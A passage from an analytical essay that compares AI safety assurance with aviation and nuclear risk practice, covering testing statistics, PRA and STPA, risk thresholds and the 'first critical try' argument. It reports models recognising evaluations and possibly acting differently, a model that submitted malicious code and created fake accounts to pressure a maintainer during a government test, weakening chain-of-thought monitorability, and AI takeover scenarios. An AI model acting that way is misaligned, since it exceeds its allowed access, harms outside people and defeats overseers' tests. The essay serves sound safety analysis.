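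Downer reports how historians of engineering have answered this kind of scepticism. Walter Vincenti argued that engineers look for what is useful and can do without certainty about what is true. Edward Constant observed that "most of our stuff works most of the time." Downer accepts this for most technology, but replies that a claim of one failure in a billion hours is itself a claim of near-certainty, so anyone who makes it can't defend it by saying that engineers don't need certainty.

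The reply seems right to me as logic, but the historical claim is harder to check.

 

The airline industry analysed its designs rigorously while it was learning from accidents, and Downer himself calls the analysis vital. Bloomfield and Rushby claim that no modern aircraft has crashed because of failed verification, which suggests that careful analysis achieved a good deal, at least for software. But most of that software also descends from earlier versions that had been in service for a long time, so either the analysis or the service experience could explain the record.

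### What testing alone could prove

Downer's argument leaves an opening for AI. If long service is what matters, software can accumulate it much faster than airplanes can.

Suppose a system fails at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance that it runs for t hours without a failure is e^(−λt). If testers have seen no failures in t hours, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the λ for which that chance is only 5%:

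e^(−λt) = 0.05, so λ = ln(20)/t ≈ 3/t

To show a rate below one failure per billion hours, testers need about 3 billion hours without a failure, or roughly 340,000 years. A single failure raises the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours.

At NASA, Butler and Finelli made a similar calculation in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). If a system has a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, testers running ten copies side by side should expect to wait about 114,000 years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies, the expected wait is 114 years, but they thought that testers could rarely afford more than ten.

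AI developers can run many more hours of tests than aircraft makers can. A million copies of a model would accumulate 3 billion hours in 3,000 hours, or about four months, which removes the objection that statistical testing takes too long. The copies also have the advantage of being identical, whereas two airliners of the same type differ slightly.

Running many copies of a superintelligence in parallel doesn't remove the other obstacles to testing it. Butler and Finelli point out that testers must also determine whether each output was correct, which often takes longer than producing it. People could not review 3 billion hours of its work. Other AI systems would have to do most of the checking, and the bound on the failure rate would be only as good as their ability to recognise a failure. The tests must also cover varied situations. If a million copies face the same thousand situations,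 their combined hours provide much less evidence than the same number of hours spent on different ones.

A developer who can test a million copies can also put a million copies to work. At one failure per billion hours each, they would produce a failure about every six weeks. If the same number of copies run for S years in testing without a failure and then for T years in use, the 95% upper bound on the chance of at least one failure in use is about 3T/S, regardless of the number of copies. Showing that this chance is below 1% for a single year of use would therefore take 300 years of testing. Aviation can tolerate a rare failure somewhere in the fleet because a crash kills at most a few hundred people and the other airplanes keep flying. The same rate would be acceptable for a superintelligence only if its failures were similarly contained.

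Butler and Finelli also examined what happens when developers test a program, fix whatever goes wrong and test again, which resembles the way AI companies use red-teaming and further training. In one experiment, the program's chance of failing on a given input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the reliability needed for flight control, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years. AI developers may have even more difficulty, because further training changes the same numbers that produce the model's other behaviour and can therefore create new faults. Littlewood concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the levels of reliability anyone can claim with scientific justification are "relatively modest". He had made a similar case with Lorenzo Strigini in 1993.

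### Tests that the system can recognise

All of these calculations depend on the test hours resembling the hours of use. Downer discusses this as the "problem of relevance", which also affects ordinary machines. The US infantry had good data on how often its rifles failed, but the humidity of Vietnam and changes in soldiers' discipline undermined much of it. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie found that engineers who tested American ballistic missiles privately doubted how far the results would apply in a war. AI researchers use the term "distribution shift" for a difference between test conditions and conditions of use.

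Unlike a rifle on a test range, an AI model can sometimes recognise that it may be undergoing a test, which researchers call "evaluation awareness". If a system behaves well only when it recognises a test, it can pass any number of tests. Volkswagen deliberately programmed diesel cars to detect an emissions test and run more cleanly during it. An AI model could learn to do the same in training without anyone intending it.

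The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, found in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that let people oversee AI are weakening. In 96% of runs of one of its tests, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). The figure doesn't show how often the model concluded that it was being tested, or whether it then acted differently.

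Anthropic has used interpretability tools, which read a model's internal states, to look for effects of test awareness on behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, by the LessWrong writer cheema (2026), reports that the readings connected test awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the behaviour, or in which direction. Without that estimate, outsiders can't work out how much to discount the test results.

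Suppose, pessimistically, that a run counts as evidence only if the model never considers that it may be in a test. If 4% of runs qualify, the four months of testing with a million copies become more than eight years. Even that would be an underestimate if the model sometimes recognised a test without writing that it had. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can solve, with no written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for models that AISI had tested earlier was about six minutes.

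A model can also behave worse when it believes it is only being tested. In July 2026 AISI asked an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and left its internet access on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the most serious case, it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it (AISI, 2026). AISI found no real-world harm.

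Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, recreated the situation in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Its stated belief about being in a test was therefore a poor predictor of its behaviour. The researchers recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

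Newer models behaved better. AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this was due to improved training or greater awareness of being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The disagreement matters for anyone hoping to reproduce aviation's learning process, because the two explanations lead to opposite conclusions about whether the problem is going away.

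These findings are about present models, but a superintelligence would probably recognise tests at least as well, because recognising a test is largely a matter of noticing details that its designers got wrong. Recognition would be harmless if the system behaved the same way whether or not it thought it was being tested, as Anthropic's constitution for Claude asks. To confirm this, testers would have to compare the system's behaviour in tests it recognises with its behaviour when it believes nobody is testing it. Evidence of the second kind becomes harder to produce as models improve.

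### Designs that keep changing

Downer argues that service experience is useful only while the design stays roughly the same. Even in aviation, it isn't always clear whether a design has stayed the same. Regulators could demand more scrutiny for a new design than for a light modification of an old one, but Downer notes that they could never perfectly define a light modification. The 737 MAX was a modification of an airplane that had been in service for decades.

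AI models change much faster than aircraft do. AISI was testing Mythos 5 in July 2026, and by mid-November Anthropic had published its assessment of Mythos 5.2, the second successor to that model. A four-month test of a million copies of Mythos 5, begun that July, would have ended at about the time Mythos 5.2 appeared.

However, version numbers can exaggerate the differences between models. Barak expects superintelligent systems to be largely scaled-up versions of current models, in which case what developers learn now would remain relevant. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) uses experience with the company's earlier models as evidence that severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment is unlikely in the newer ones, which is the kind of argument Downer finds in aviation. The report also lists as a limitation that relevant capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale.

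That limitation is more serious for superintelligence than for the next ordinary release. When Boeing builds a new airliner, it tries to keep most of what matters for safety within the range covered by earlier airplanes. A developer trying to reach superintelligence deliberately goes beyond the range of earlier models in the respect that matters most. Barak himself compares AI's likely progress over a decade to going from bicycles to spaceships, and says that AI won't have 50 years to repeat aviation's improvement.

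A developer could imitate aviation more closely by increasing capability slightly, leaving the model in service for years, and investigating its failures before increasing capability again. The technology allows this, but AI companies would have to give up the kind of commercial advantage that aircraft manufacturers gave up. Anthropic followed Mythos 5 quickly with Mythos 5.2, which suggests that it, at least, isn't doing so.

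### Finding out what went wrong

Learning from failures also requires noticing them. An airliner crash is hard to miss, but an AI failure may occur in one conversation among millions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a search of roughly 141,000 transcripts found three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. In August, Anthropic examined a set of transcripts that the search had missed and found a fourth case, from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Barak adds that aviation has a simple measure of success, whether the airplane landed safely, while a general-purpose AI can go wrong in too many ways for any single measure.

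Outside investigators have less freedom than the NTSB. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes of METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) using only Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review. It made no redactions, and the reviewers expected different terms in future.

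Once somebody has found a failure, somebody has to explain it. In *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*, also from the supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI with the *Titan*, a submersible that took paying customers to the wreck of the *Titanic*. Its operator, OceanGate, answered doubts about the carbon-fibre hull by pointing to the acoustic sensors and strain gauges that monitored it. In January 2018 its director of marine operations, David Lochridge, warned that repeated pressure could damage the hull and that a failure might take only milliseconds. OceanGate fired him. On 15 July 2022 passengers heard a loud bang during an ascent, and the gauges recorded a permanent change in strain. The company did not treat this as an emergency. The *Titan* made several more deep dives, then imploded on 18 June 2023, killing everyone aboard.

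OceanGate had the right measurements but no theory for interpreting them. Experts could still examine the wreckage and determine that repeated dives had pulled the layers of the hull apart. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI is in a worse position, because even after a disaster nobody would know what the AI had been thinking.

This is too strong for present models. AISI's researchers had transcripts of what Mythos 5 did and could run the same model through copies of the incident repeatedly. Either would help a crash investigator. But their results were less useful than those of the NTSB's fan-blade investigation, which identified a part and an age at which to inspect it. AISI identified a pattern of behaviour and found something similar in models from other companies, but did not explain why newer models do better. The invalid justifications were part of the difficulty, since an investigator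 can't rely on a model's written reasoning as an honest record of its motives.

That record is also becoming less informative. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that GPT-6 Astra shows "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability", meaning that its written reasoning is less useful for detecting misbehaviour. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many properties oversight depends on are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

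Interpretability could provide the missing diagnosis. Barak doubts that researchers will ever read a model reliably enough to guarantee its safety, because he expects its internal workings to be messy. He still thinks interpretability is useful for diagnosis, such as finding out which of two training methods leads to more deception. Diagnosing a failure is easier than guaranteeing safety because an investigator needs to explain only one failure, can combine internal readings with transcripts and replays, and can check an explanation by changing the suspected cause and rerunning the incident. If that worked, AI developers could learn from each failure faster than the aviation industry ever did.

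Interpretability researchers can already take readings from inside AI models, as Anthropic did to study test awareness. They mostly lack a tested account of which readings are dangerous, as OceanGate did. Engineers had predicted where a fan blade would be under most stress before one cracked there, which gave investigators good reason to trust their explanation. An internal reading of an AI model would deserve similar trust if it had repeatedly predicted the model's later behavior. Anthropic's 43% figure for test awareness in Mythos 5.2 doesn't meet that standard, because nobody has published how much the awareness changed what the model did.

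## Can the dangers be listed and their probability calculated in advance?

Before a new kind of machine has a service record, engineers try to work out on paper what could go wrong and how likely it is. They use two main families of methods. Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) calculates the chance of an accident from the chances of failures that lead to it. Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson of MIT developed, identifies commands that would be dangerous in some circumstances, and normally produces no numerical estimate of risk.

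### Event trees and fault trees

Suppose that some fault disturbs a reactor's normal cooling about once in 100 years. The emergency cooling fails once in every 1,000 times the operators need it, and the core then melts. The containment building fails to hold the radioactivity in one meltdown out of 100. The chance of a release in any given year is:

1/100 × 1/1,000 × 1/100 = 1/10,000,000

Analysts draw this as an event tree, which starts with the fault and branches at each safeguard depending on whether it works. The tree also includes milder outcomes. In this example, the core melts about once in 100,000 years, and the building contains 99 out of 100 meltdowns.

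The figure of 1 in 1,000 for the emergency cooling comes from a fault tree, which works backwards from a failure to the combinations of causes that could produce it. Say the system has two pumps, either of which is enough, and each fails one time in 50. Both fail together one time in 2,500, a probability of 0.0004. But the pumps also share a power supply, which fails with a probability of 0.0006. Adding the two probabilities gives 0.001. The tree is useful even to someone who distrusts the total, because it shows that a second power supply would help more than a third pump.

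Like the aviation calculation, this one assumes that the failures are independent. If the original fault were an earthquake that also cracked the containment building, the last factor would be close to 1 and a release would be about 100 times as likely. PRA can include such a common-cause failure, but only if somebody has thought of it.

### How the reactor estimates turned out

The first large-scale use of both kinds of tree was the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC's) *Reactor Safety Study* (1975). Sixty people worked on it over three years under Norman Rasmussen of MIT. They had to estimate the risk rather than measure it, because American reactors of the relevant types had run for about 200 reactor-years without a meltdown. The study put an individual's chance of dying in a reactor accident at 1 in 5 billion a year, against 1 in 4,000 for a motor accident. It gave the uncertainty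 in its accident probabilities as roughly a factor of five in either direction.

According to *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), an account by the NRC's historian Tom Wellock, the Atomic Energy Commission, which began the study, wanted to convince the public that reactors were safe. A review committee under the physicist Harold Lewis later praised the method, but called some of the calculations "indefensible" and criticised the "soothing tones" of the executive summary, which the NRC then disavowed. Two months later, in March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down. The study had listed small coolant leaks and operator error as significant contributors to the risk of a meltdown. Both occurred in the accident, and PRA came back into favour.

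So the study's list of dangers was better than its estimate of their total probability. *The WASH-1400 Reactor Safety Study* points out that the study predicted one core-damage accident per 20,000 years of reactor operation, and that only about 500 had passed by the time of Three Mile Island. That one accident could have been bad luck, and the study hadn't covered that type of reactor. But *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) counts three to five core-damage events in 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years, depending on whether the three meltdowns at Fukushima count as one. That is four to ten times the predicted rate. If the prediction had been right, the chance of three or more separate accidents in that time would have been only about 1% to 4%. A more cautious estimate of one per 10,000 reactor-years fits the record better, giving a chance of 8% to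 19%.

The NRC objects in its PRA guidance that such comparisons treat all reactors as interchangeable, when plants differ widely and have become safer, partly because of what earlier PRAs found. This is a fair objection to using the world's accident count to judge a particular modern plant, but a weaker defence of the 1975 figure, which people used to reassure the public about reactors in general. *WASH-1400* (1981), a paper in the journal *Nuclear Technology*, reported that the 1975 study's error bounds were not necessarily "greatly understated", contrary to the Lewis committee's claim, but it was published before Chernobyl and Fukushima. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015), a statistical study of nuclear accidents, cites a chairman of the industry's own World Association of Nuclear Operators as saying that the industry was overconfident about risk.

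An error of a factor of four to ten is not bad for a first attempt at a difficult calculation. But reactor analysts had known physics, parts they could test, and a list of possible accidents that turned out to be largely right. They also learned the size of their error from real accidents, after which the industry and everyone else could still do better.

### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) usually starts from something that fails. Leveson (2019), in *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War*, argues that this no longer fits complex systems, because their parts can together cause an accident even when each works as specified, as happened with the Mars Polar Lander. In another example, a US Navy pilot on a planned test aimed at the aircraft in front and tried to fire a dummy missile. Nobody involved seems to have known that the software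 would substitute a better-placed missile if the chosen one had a poor line of fire. An antenna was in the dummy's way, so the software fired a live missile.

A fault tree for that aircraft could have given every component a failure rate of zero. Leveson's accident model, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), instead treats safety as a matter of control. A controller, which may be a computer, a pilot, a manager or a regulator, sends commands to a process and receives feedback about it. An accident happens when the controls fail to keep the whole system within safe limits.

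STPA is the method of hazard analysis that Leveson built on this model. The analysts first decide which losses they want to prevent and which hazards could lead to them. They then draw a diagram of who controls what, and what feedback each controller gets. Next, they go through every command in the diagram and ask whether it could be dangerous in any of four ways:

- the controller doesn't give it when it is needed;
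- the controller gives it when it is harmful;
- it comes too early, too late or in the wrong order;
- it stops too soon or goes on too long.

Finally, they work out how each of these might happen. At Three Mile Island, for example, a valve had stuck open, but the operators made things much worse by cutting back the emergency cooling because their instruments suggested that the system contained too much water. In STPA's terms, a necessary command stopped too soon because the controller had a false picture of the process.

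There is some evidence that STPA finds defects. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) describes a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects using the method. Google estimated that doing the analysis at the start would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. The estimate is Google's own and was made in hindsight, but the analysis took little staff time.

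Leveson also has a more basic objection to PRA. Failures must be random to have a meaningful probability, and she says that those of software and people are not. A pump wears out at a measurable rate, whereas a program with a design error makes the same mistake whenever the right circumstances arise. One possible reply is that the circumstances arise at random, so the mistakes do too. Butler and Finelli's calculations for flight software rely on a similar assumption, which is reasonable for an autopilot because it doesn't influence the weather or search for its own bugs. The assumption would fail for a superintelligence working against its operators, because the system could look for circumstances in which a safeguard doesn't work and then bring them about.

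STPA doesn't require probabilities, but it does require analysts to draw a diagram of the system's commands and channels. They can examine only the ones they have drawn, and a system much more capable than they are might find others. Leveson doesn't present her method as a solution to this. She wrote that AI should be prohibited in the control of nuclear weapons because nobody could make it trustworthy in the foreseeable future, even with new methods of analysis.

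### Attempts on today's AI

Engineers can measure how often a pump fails, but an AI model has no parts they could test one at a time. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) compares assessing an AI model's risks to modelling a control system whose logic might rewrite itself while running.

They replace the parts with "aspects" of the AI system, such as what it can do, what it knows and what it has access to. Assessors trace paths forward from these aspects to possible harms to society, and backward from the harms. They then assign each path a severity and a likelihood, using bands that span orders of magnitude, and a workbook combines the results into a report card. One suggested formula for the likelihood multiplies the chance that the AI has a dangerous capability, the chance that somebody would then misuse that capability, and the chance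 that the misuse would cause harm.

This has the form of a reactor PRA, but the numbers in its bands come from the assessors' judgement. The framework is still better than a vague assurance because it makes the assessors write down their evidence and assumptions, which lets other people find where they disagree.

Cyberattacks are easier to model because criminals have left a long record of them. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of attack. For each, it estimates the number of attackers, the number of attempts per attacker, the chance of success and the damage, with and without AI. Nine security experts estimated how much an AI with a given score on two hacking benchmarks would change these figures, but for only one of the nine scenarios. Language models playing the part of experts supplied a large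 number of estimates, which one person checked for implausible values.

In the risk models, the best AI of the time increased the expected harm in seven of the nine scenarios. The researchers advise against using their exact figures for decisions, and their comparison of human experts with language models is probably more informative than the totals. The language models gave lower estimates of total risk and were more confident. As the benchmark tasks became harder, the gap between their estimates and the human ones grew, and the human experts disagreed more with one another. So the estimates were least reliable for the most capable AI, and a superintelligence would be able to do tasks much harder than any in either benchmark.

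In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) report on a workshop with 22 experts. They find that most current risk models assume their inputs are independent, which they consider seldom justified. The number of possible connections between inputs also rises quickly, from ten pairs with five inputs to 45 with ten. Expert judgement doesn't remove the need for data, because experts struggle to give informed estimates without something to calibrate them on. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) says that the limits of expert judgement in this field remain underexplored.

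Mylius tried STPA on an AI company's arrangements for overseeing an AI agent it didn't fully trust, and found both technical and organisational contributing causes that a less systematic analysis might miss. At the time, the leading companies' safety frameworks mentioned workshops and expert discussions but described no structured method of identifying hazards. STPA would clearly improve on that. Mylius doesn't claim that only STPA could have found these causes, and suggests using it alongside existing evaluations.

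But no method can show that its list of dangers is complete before a system goes into use, as Siddique (2026) points out in *The Competence Shadow*. He expects five experienced engineers to produce five different fault trees for the same machine. Mylius hopes that AI could do more of the work, but Siddique warns that engineers who start from an AI's list will spend most of their time checking it and less time looking for what it left out. He estimates, without having measured it, that checking would take 60% to 70% of their time. He recommends that people do their own analysis first, or separately, and compare it with the AI's afterwards. This would be even more important if the AI helping to write the list were also the system under examination.

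### How much risk is acceptable?

Even if the probability of a danger could be calculated perfectly, someone would still have to decide whether it was low enough. In *Establishing AI risk thresholds*, Özcan compared AI with nuclear power, aviation, food and medicines, and found that in those industries government agencies commonly make this decision and companies must show that they comply. AI developers mostly decide for themselves.

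| Field | Who sets the limit | What it applies to | Typical limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Regulator | Calculated frequency of core damage | About 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year |
| Aviation | Regulator | Failures that would prevent safe flight and landing | Below 1 in a billion per flight hour |
| Medicines | Regulator | Harm to patients, weighed against benefit | No single number; it depends on the illness and the alternatives |
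| Frontier AI | Mostly the developer | Dangerous abilities of the model | A description of an ability, usually without a probability |

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, draw attention to the last row. An AI company typically promises extra precautions once a model reaches a certain level of ability, such as giving "meaningful uplift" to someone trying to make a biological weapon. This is a threshold for a source of risk, and it includes no estimate of how likely an attack would be or how much the precautions would reduce that likelihood. California's law SB 53 goes a little further by describing the size of the harm, which Jackson and colleagues give as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, but it doesn't set a tolerable probability for such a harm.

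Medicines regulators manage without a fixed number for acceptable risk. They can approve a cancer drug with side effects that nobody would accept in a headache pill. But they can compare patients who took the drug with patients who didn't, and most of the people who bear the risk are the ones who might benefit. Neither would be true of a superintelligence that could endanger everybody, so medicines are a weaker model for AI than they may look.

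*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) looked at five industries, including nuclear power, aviation and finance, and found that each combines probability estimates with fixed requirements for the outcomes it considers unacceptable. For example, no single fault may cause a catastrophe in an airliner, and engineers can check a design against this rule without knowing how often anything fails. Touzet and colleagues would like AI to have similar guarantees but think present models are too opaque for this, so they recommend research into provably safe AI.

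### When the calculation is wrong

The reactor example gave a release once in 10 million years, provided that the calculation was right. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how much depends on that condition. Let X be the disaster and A the event that the argument is sound. Then:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

A safety report gives only P(X | A), the probability of disaster if its argument is sound. Suppose the report puts this at 1 in 10 million for a reactor, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1 in 100 chance of disaster if it is. The possibility of a flawed argument then adds a risk of 1 in 100,000, which is 100 times the figure in the report. Another safeguard on the reactor could reduce the reported figure to 1 in a billion, but the total risk would hardly change.

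Whether a possible flaw in a risk estimate matters depends on the stakes. Ord and colleagues imagine that society would accept a physics experiment that caused 1,000 expected deaths. If the disaster would kill all 6.5 billion people then alive, its probability would have to be below 1 in 6.5 million. A calculated risk of 1 in 10 million would be acceptable, since it implies 650 expected deaths. Including the chance that the estimate is flawed raises expected deaths to more than 65,000.

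The figure of 1 in 1,000 is only a rough guess. Ord and colleagues support it with an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. The data come from biomedicine, and a reactor study that many people have checked may well be more reliable. They admit that the chance of disaster if the argument fails is even harder to estimate. But the error term would have to be thousands of times smaller to stop mattering to a claim of one in a billion.

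Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in New York, some people worried that it might create a form of matter that would convert the whole Earth into more of the same. An influential analysis put the risk below 2 in a billion per year, using an argument with about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the whole argument would have a 0.3% chance of being wrong. The argument did have a flaw. It relied partly on the fact that natural collisions hadn't already destroyed the Earth, but if they had, nobody would be here to notice. The experts missed this, and Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed it out after the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected limit was even lower, so the flaw hadn't concealed a danger.

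According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), one of the physicists who assessed the Large Hadron Collider spoke of a risk below 10⁻⁴⁰, but no human argument is that reliable. Several independent arguments are a better defence, because the second still applies if the first fails. The collider's safety assessment first argued that any tiny black holes would evaporate. If they didn't, they would probably be unable to lose their electric charge, in which case cosmic rays would already have produced dangerous ones. If that was wrong too, the black holes would either grow too slowly to matter or already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. The assessment could draw on billions of years of similar collisions in nature, and nobody building a superintelligence would have comparable evidence.

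The correction is large only when the original estimate is tiny. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) observes that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny, and a possible flaw makes little difference to an estimate of 10%. The correction can also lower a high estimate. Yudkowsky and Soares are close to certain that a superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone, and their argument has many steps as well. If an argument for a 99% chance of disaster has a 10% chance of being flawed, and the risk would be 20% in that case, the total drops to about 91%, which is still very high.

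### One calculation that held and one that didn't

In 1942 Edward Teller raised the possibility that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. The explosion might make nitrogen nuclei fuse, releasing enough heat to keep the reaction going in the surrounding air. Hans Bethe soon judged this practically impossible. A 1946 Los Alamos report by Konopinski, Marvin and Teller compared the energy fusion would add with the energy the hot gas would lose as radiation. Even with assumptions about the reactions that favored ignition, the losses were always larger, by a factor of at least about 1.6. The report still recommended further work, because its argument was complex and had little experimental support.

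Nuclear tests didn't ignite the atmosphere, but the designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo test predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died. Ord and colleagues use the case to separate three ways an argument can fail. The theory may be wrong, the model may leave out something the theory would have covered, or the arithmetic may contain a mistake. At Castle Bravo the theory was adequate, but the model omitted the contribution of lithium-7.

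Excellent physicists did both calculations, and they knew that the stakes were high. The most important difference, it seems to me, is that the designers predicting the yield had to include every reaction that contributed much energy, while the physicists ruling out ignition needed only an upper limit. They could therefore replace what they didn't know with a pessimistic assumption. An omitted process could have made the upper limit wrong too, but conservation of energy and a good understanding of radiation helped them judge what might be missing.

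### A Compton constant for AI

According to Pearl Buck's 1959 account of their conversation, Arthur Compton, who directed much of the wartime work on plutonium, would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the Earth by igniting the atmosphere had been more than about three in a million. The calculated chance was slightly lower. Bethe disputed this story and said there had never been such a chance. The 1946 report contains an energy balance but no such probability.

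In 2025 Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, proposed that AI companies calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that people would lose control of a superintelligence. He estimated it at above 90% if there is a race to build one. He hoped that companies would have to produce a number instead of saying they felt good about their systems, and that agreement on the number would create political support for international safety rules.

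The difficulty is finding a theory that could play the role of physics. Scaling laws aren't enough, because they forecast a model's performance and not its aims. *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), by Tegmark and three colleagues, makes a start on a more relevant theory. It treats oversight as a contest between a weaker AI and a stronger one, gives both sides Elo ratings, as in chess, and measures how the weaker side's chance of success changes with the gap in general ability. It then calculates how well a chain of overseers, each supervising a slightly stronger system, would do against a system 400 points above the first overseer. The calculated success rate was about 52% in a debating game and between 9% and 14% in three other games.

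This is a real calculation, and other researchers can test its assumptions. But it is based on games between language models from 2025, and the chance that it is inadequate for a superintelligence is far higher than 1 in 1,000. If that chance is closer to one half, the answer depends mostly on the unknown term in Ord and colleagues' formula, whatever the results of the games. Tegmark's figure of more than 90% also depends on his judgement about how the race would go.

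The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that probabilities of human extinction from AI were too unreliable to guide policy. A forecaster can get a probability from the frequency of similar events, from a theory, or from personal judgement. They said that AI has no suitable past events and no adequate theory, so forecasters have to rely on judgement, which nobody has shown to be reliable for this kind of question. *Big Bang, Low Bar* takes the opposing view that risk managers often have to work with imprecise and disputed probabilities, and that there is no alternative when doing nothing is also a choice.

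I think both are right about part of the problem, because different decisions require different precision. To show that a superintelligence was as safe as regulators require reactors or airliners to be, a developer would need a very low estimate of the probability of disaster and an argument reliable enough to support it, and nobody has either. A case for delay could rest on a much cruder estimate, since a 1% chance of killing everyone and a 20% chance would both be far above any limit in the table. Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that such an estimate is still a guess, even when people use it to restrict a technology. But aviation and nuclear regulators require the manufacturer to prove that its design is safe, and they refuse a licence if it has no calculation.

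## Can a superintelligence be made to work safely on its first real use?

Engineers who can't calculate a risk reliably usually fall back on trial and error. They build something, see how it fails, and build a better one. Yudkowsky has argued for years that people can't do this with superintelligence, because the first serious failure would leave nobody to build the next version. If so, the developers of a superintelligence are like engineers launching a space probe, who can test many things on the ground but can't retrieve the probe when something breaks.

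### The single-chance argument

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* divides AI development into a "before" and an "after", according to Adler's review. In the "before" period, AI is too weak to kill everyone and can't stop its developers from changing its goals. In the "after" period, a superintelligence that tried to kill everyone would succeed, so it must never try. Developers can test their ideas only on the weaker AI, but those ideas have to work on the superintelligence.

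This argument rests on three claims: at some point AI will be able to take power if it tries, the conditions at that point will differ in some important way from those of every earlier test, and if AI does take power, nobody will be able to undo it.

Yudkowsky called a superintelligence's first real use the "first critical try" in *AGI Ruin* (2022). He wrote that human science could align a superintelligence with a hundred years and unlimited retries. He didn't claim that experiments on weaker AI were useless, although the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano accused him of often blurring that claim with the claim that alignment must work on the first critical try. *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (Yudkowsky, 2026) says that people will learn from weaker systems, but not enough.

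So the disagreement is about how much they will learn. Sam Marks, another AI safety researcher, accepts in a comment on Yudkowsky's post that there will be critical tries, but expects that preparing with weaker AIs could substantially change the chance of surviving them. He complains that Yudkowsky rarely engages with the best reasons for thinking so. The complaint seems fair, because the post shows that preparation can fall short but doesn't estimate how far short it would fall for AI.

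Yudkowsky's main reason for pessimism is that the conditions that make a test safe also make it different from real use. Lending someone ten dollars doesn't show whether they can be trusted with a billion, because although the person may be exactly the same in both cases, only the billion is worth stealing. Similarly, a weak AI that reasons correctly will conclude that it can't overpower humanity, so developers can learn little from its good behaviour about what it would do if it could.

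Having only one chance is a problem when failure is reasonably likely and people can't learn enough beforehand in similar but safer situations. In *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment*, Joe Carlsmith (2024) points out that a sip from a new bottle of water is also a critical try, because a drinker who found out it was poisoned couldn't learn from the mistake, but nobody worries because poison is so unlikely. He also notes that the engineers who landed people on the moon learned enough beforehand.

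Carlsmith also questions whether a critical try has to happen at all. He ties it to a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning the ability to kill or disempower all humans. One AI might have this ability alone, several might have it if they coordinated, or several might disempower humanity by seeking power separately at around the same time. People could prevent the first case by keeping the rest of the world strong enough to resist any one AI, which Carlsmith thinks is plausible and worth working towards. The second case is harder to prevent, because the world would probably rely on some superintelligent AIs to restrain others. If development continues unabated, he expects some group of AIs to eventually be able to take over together.

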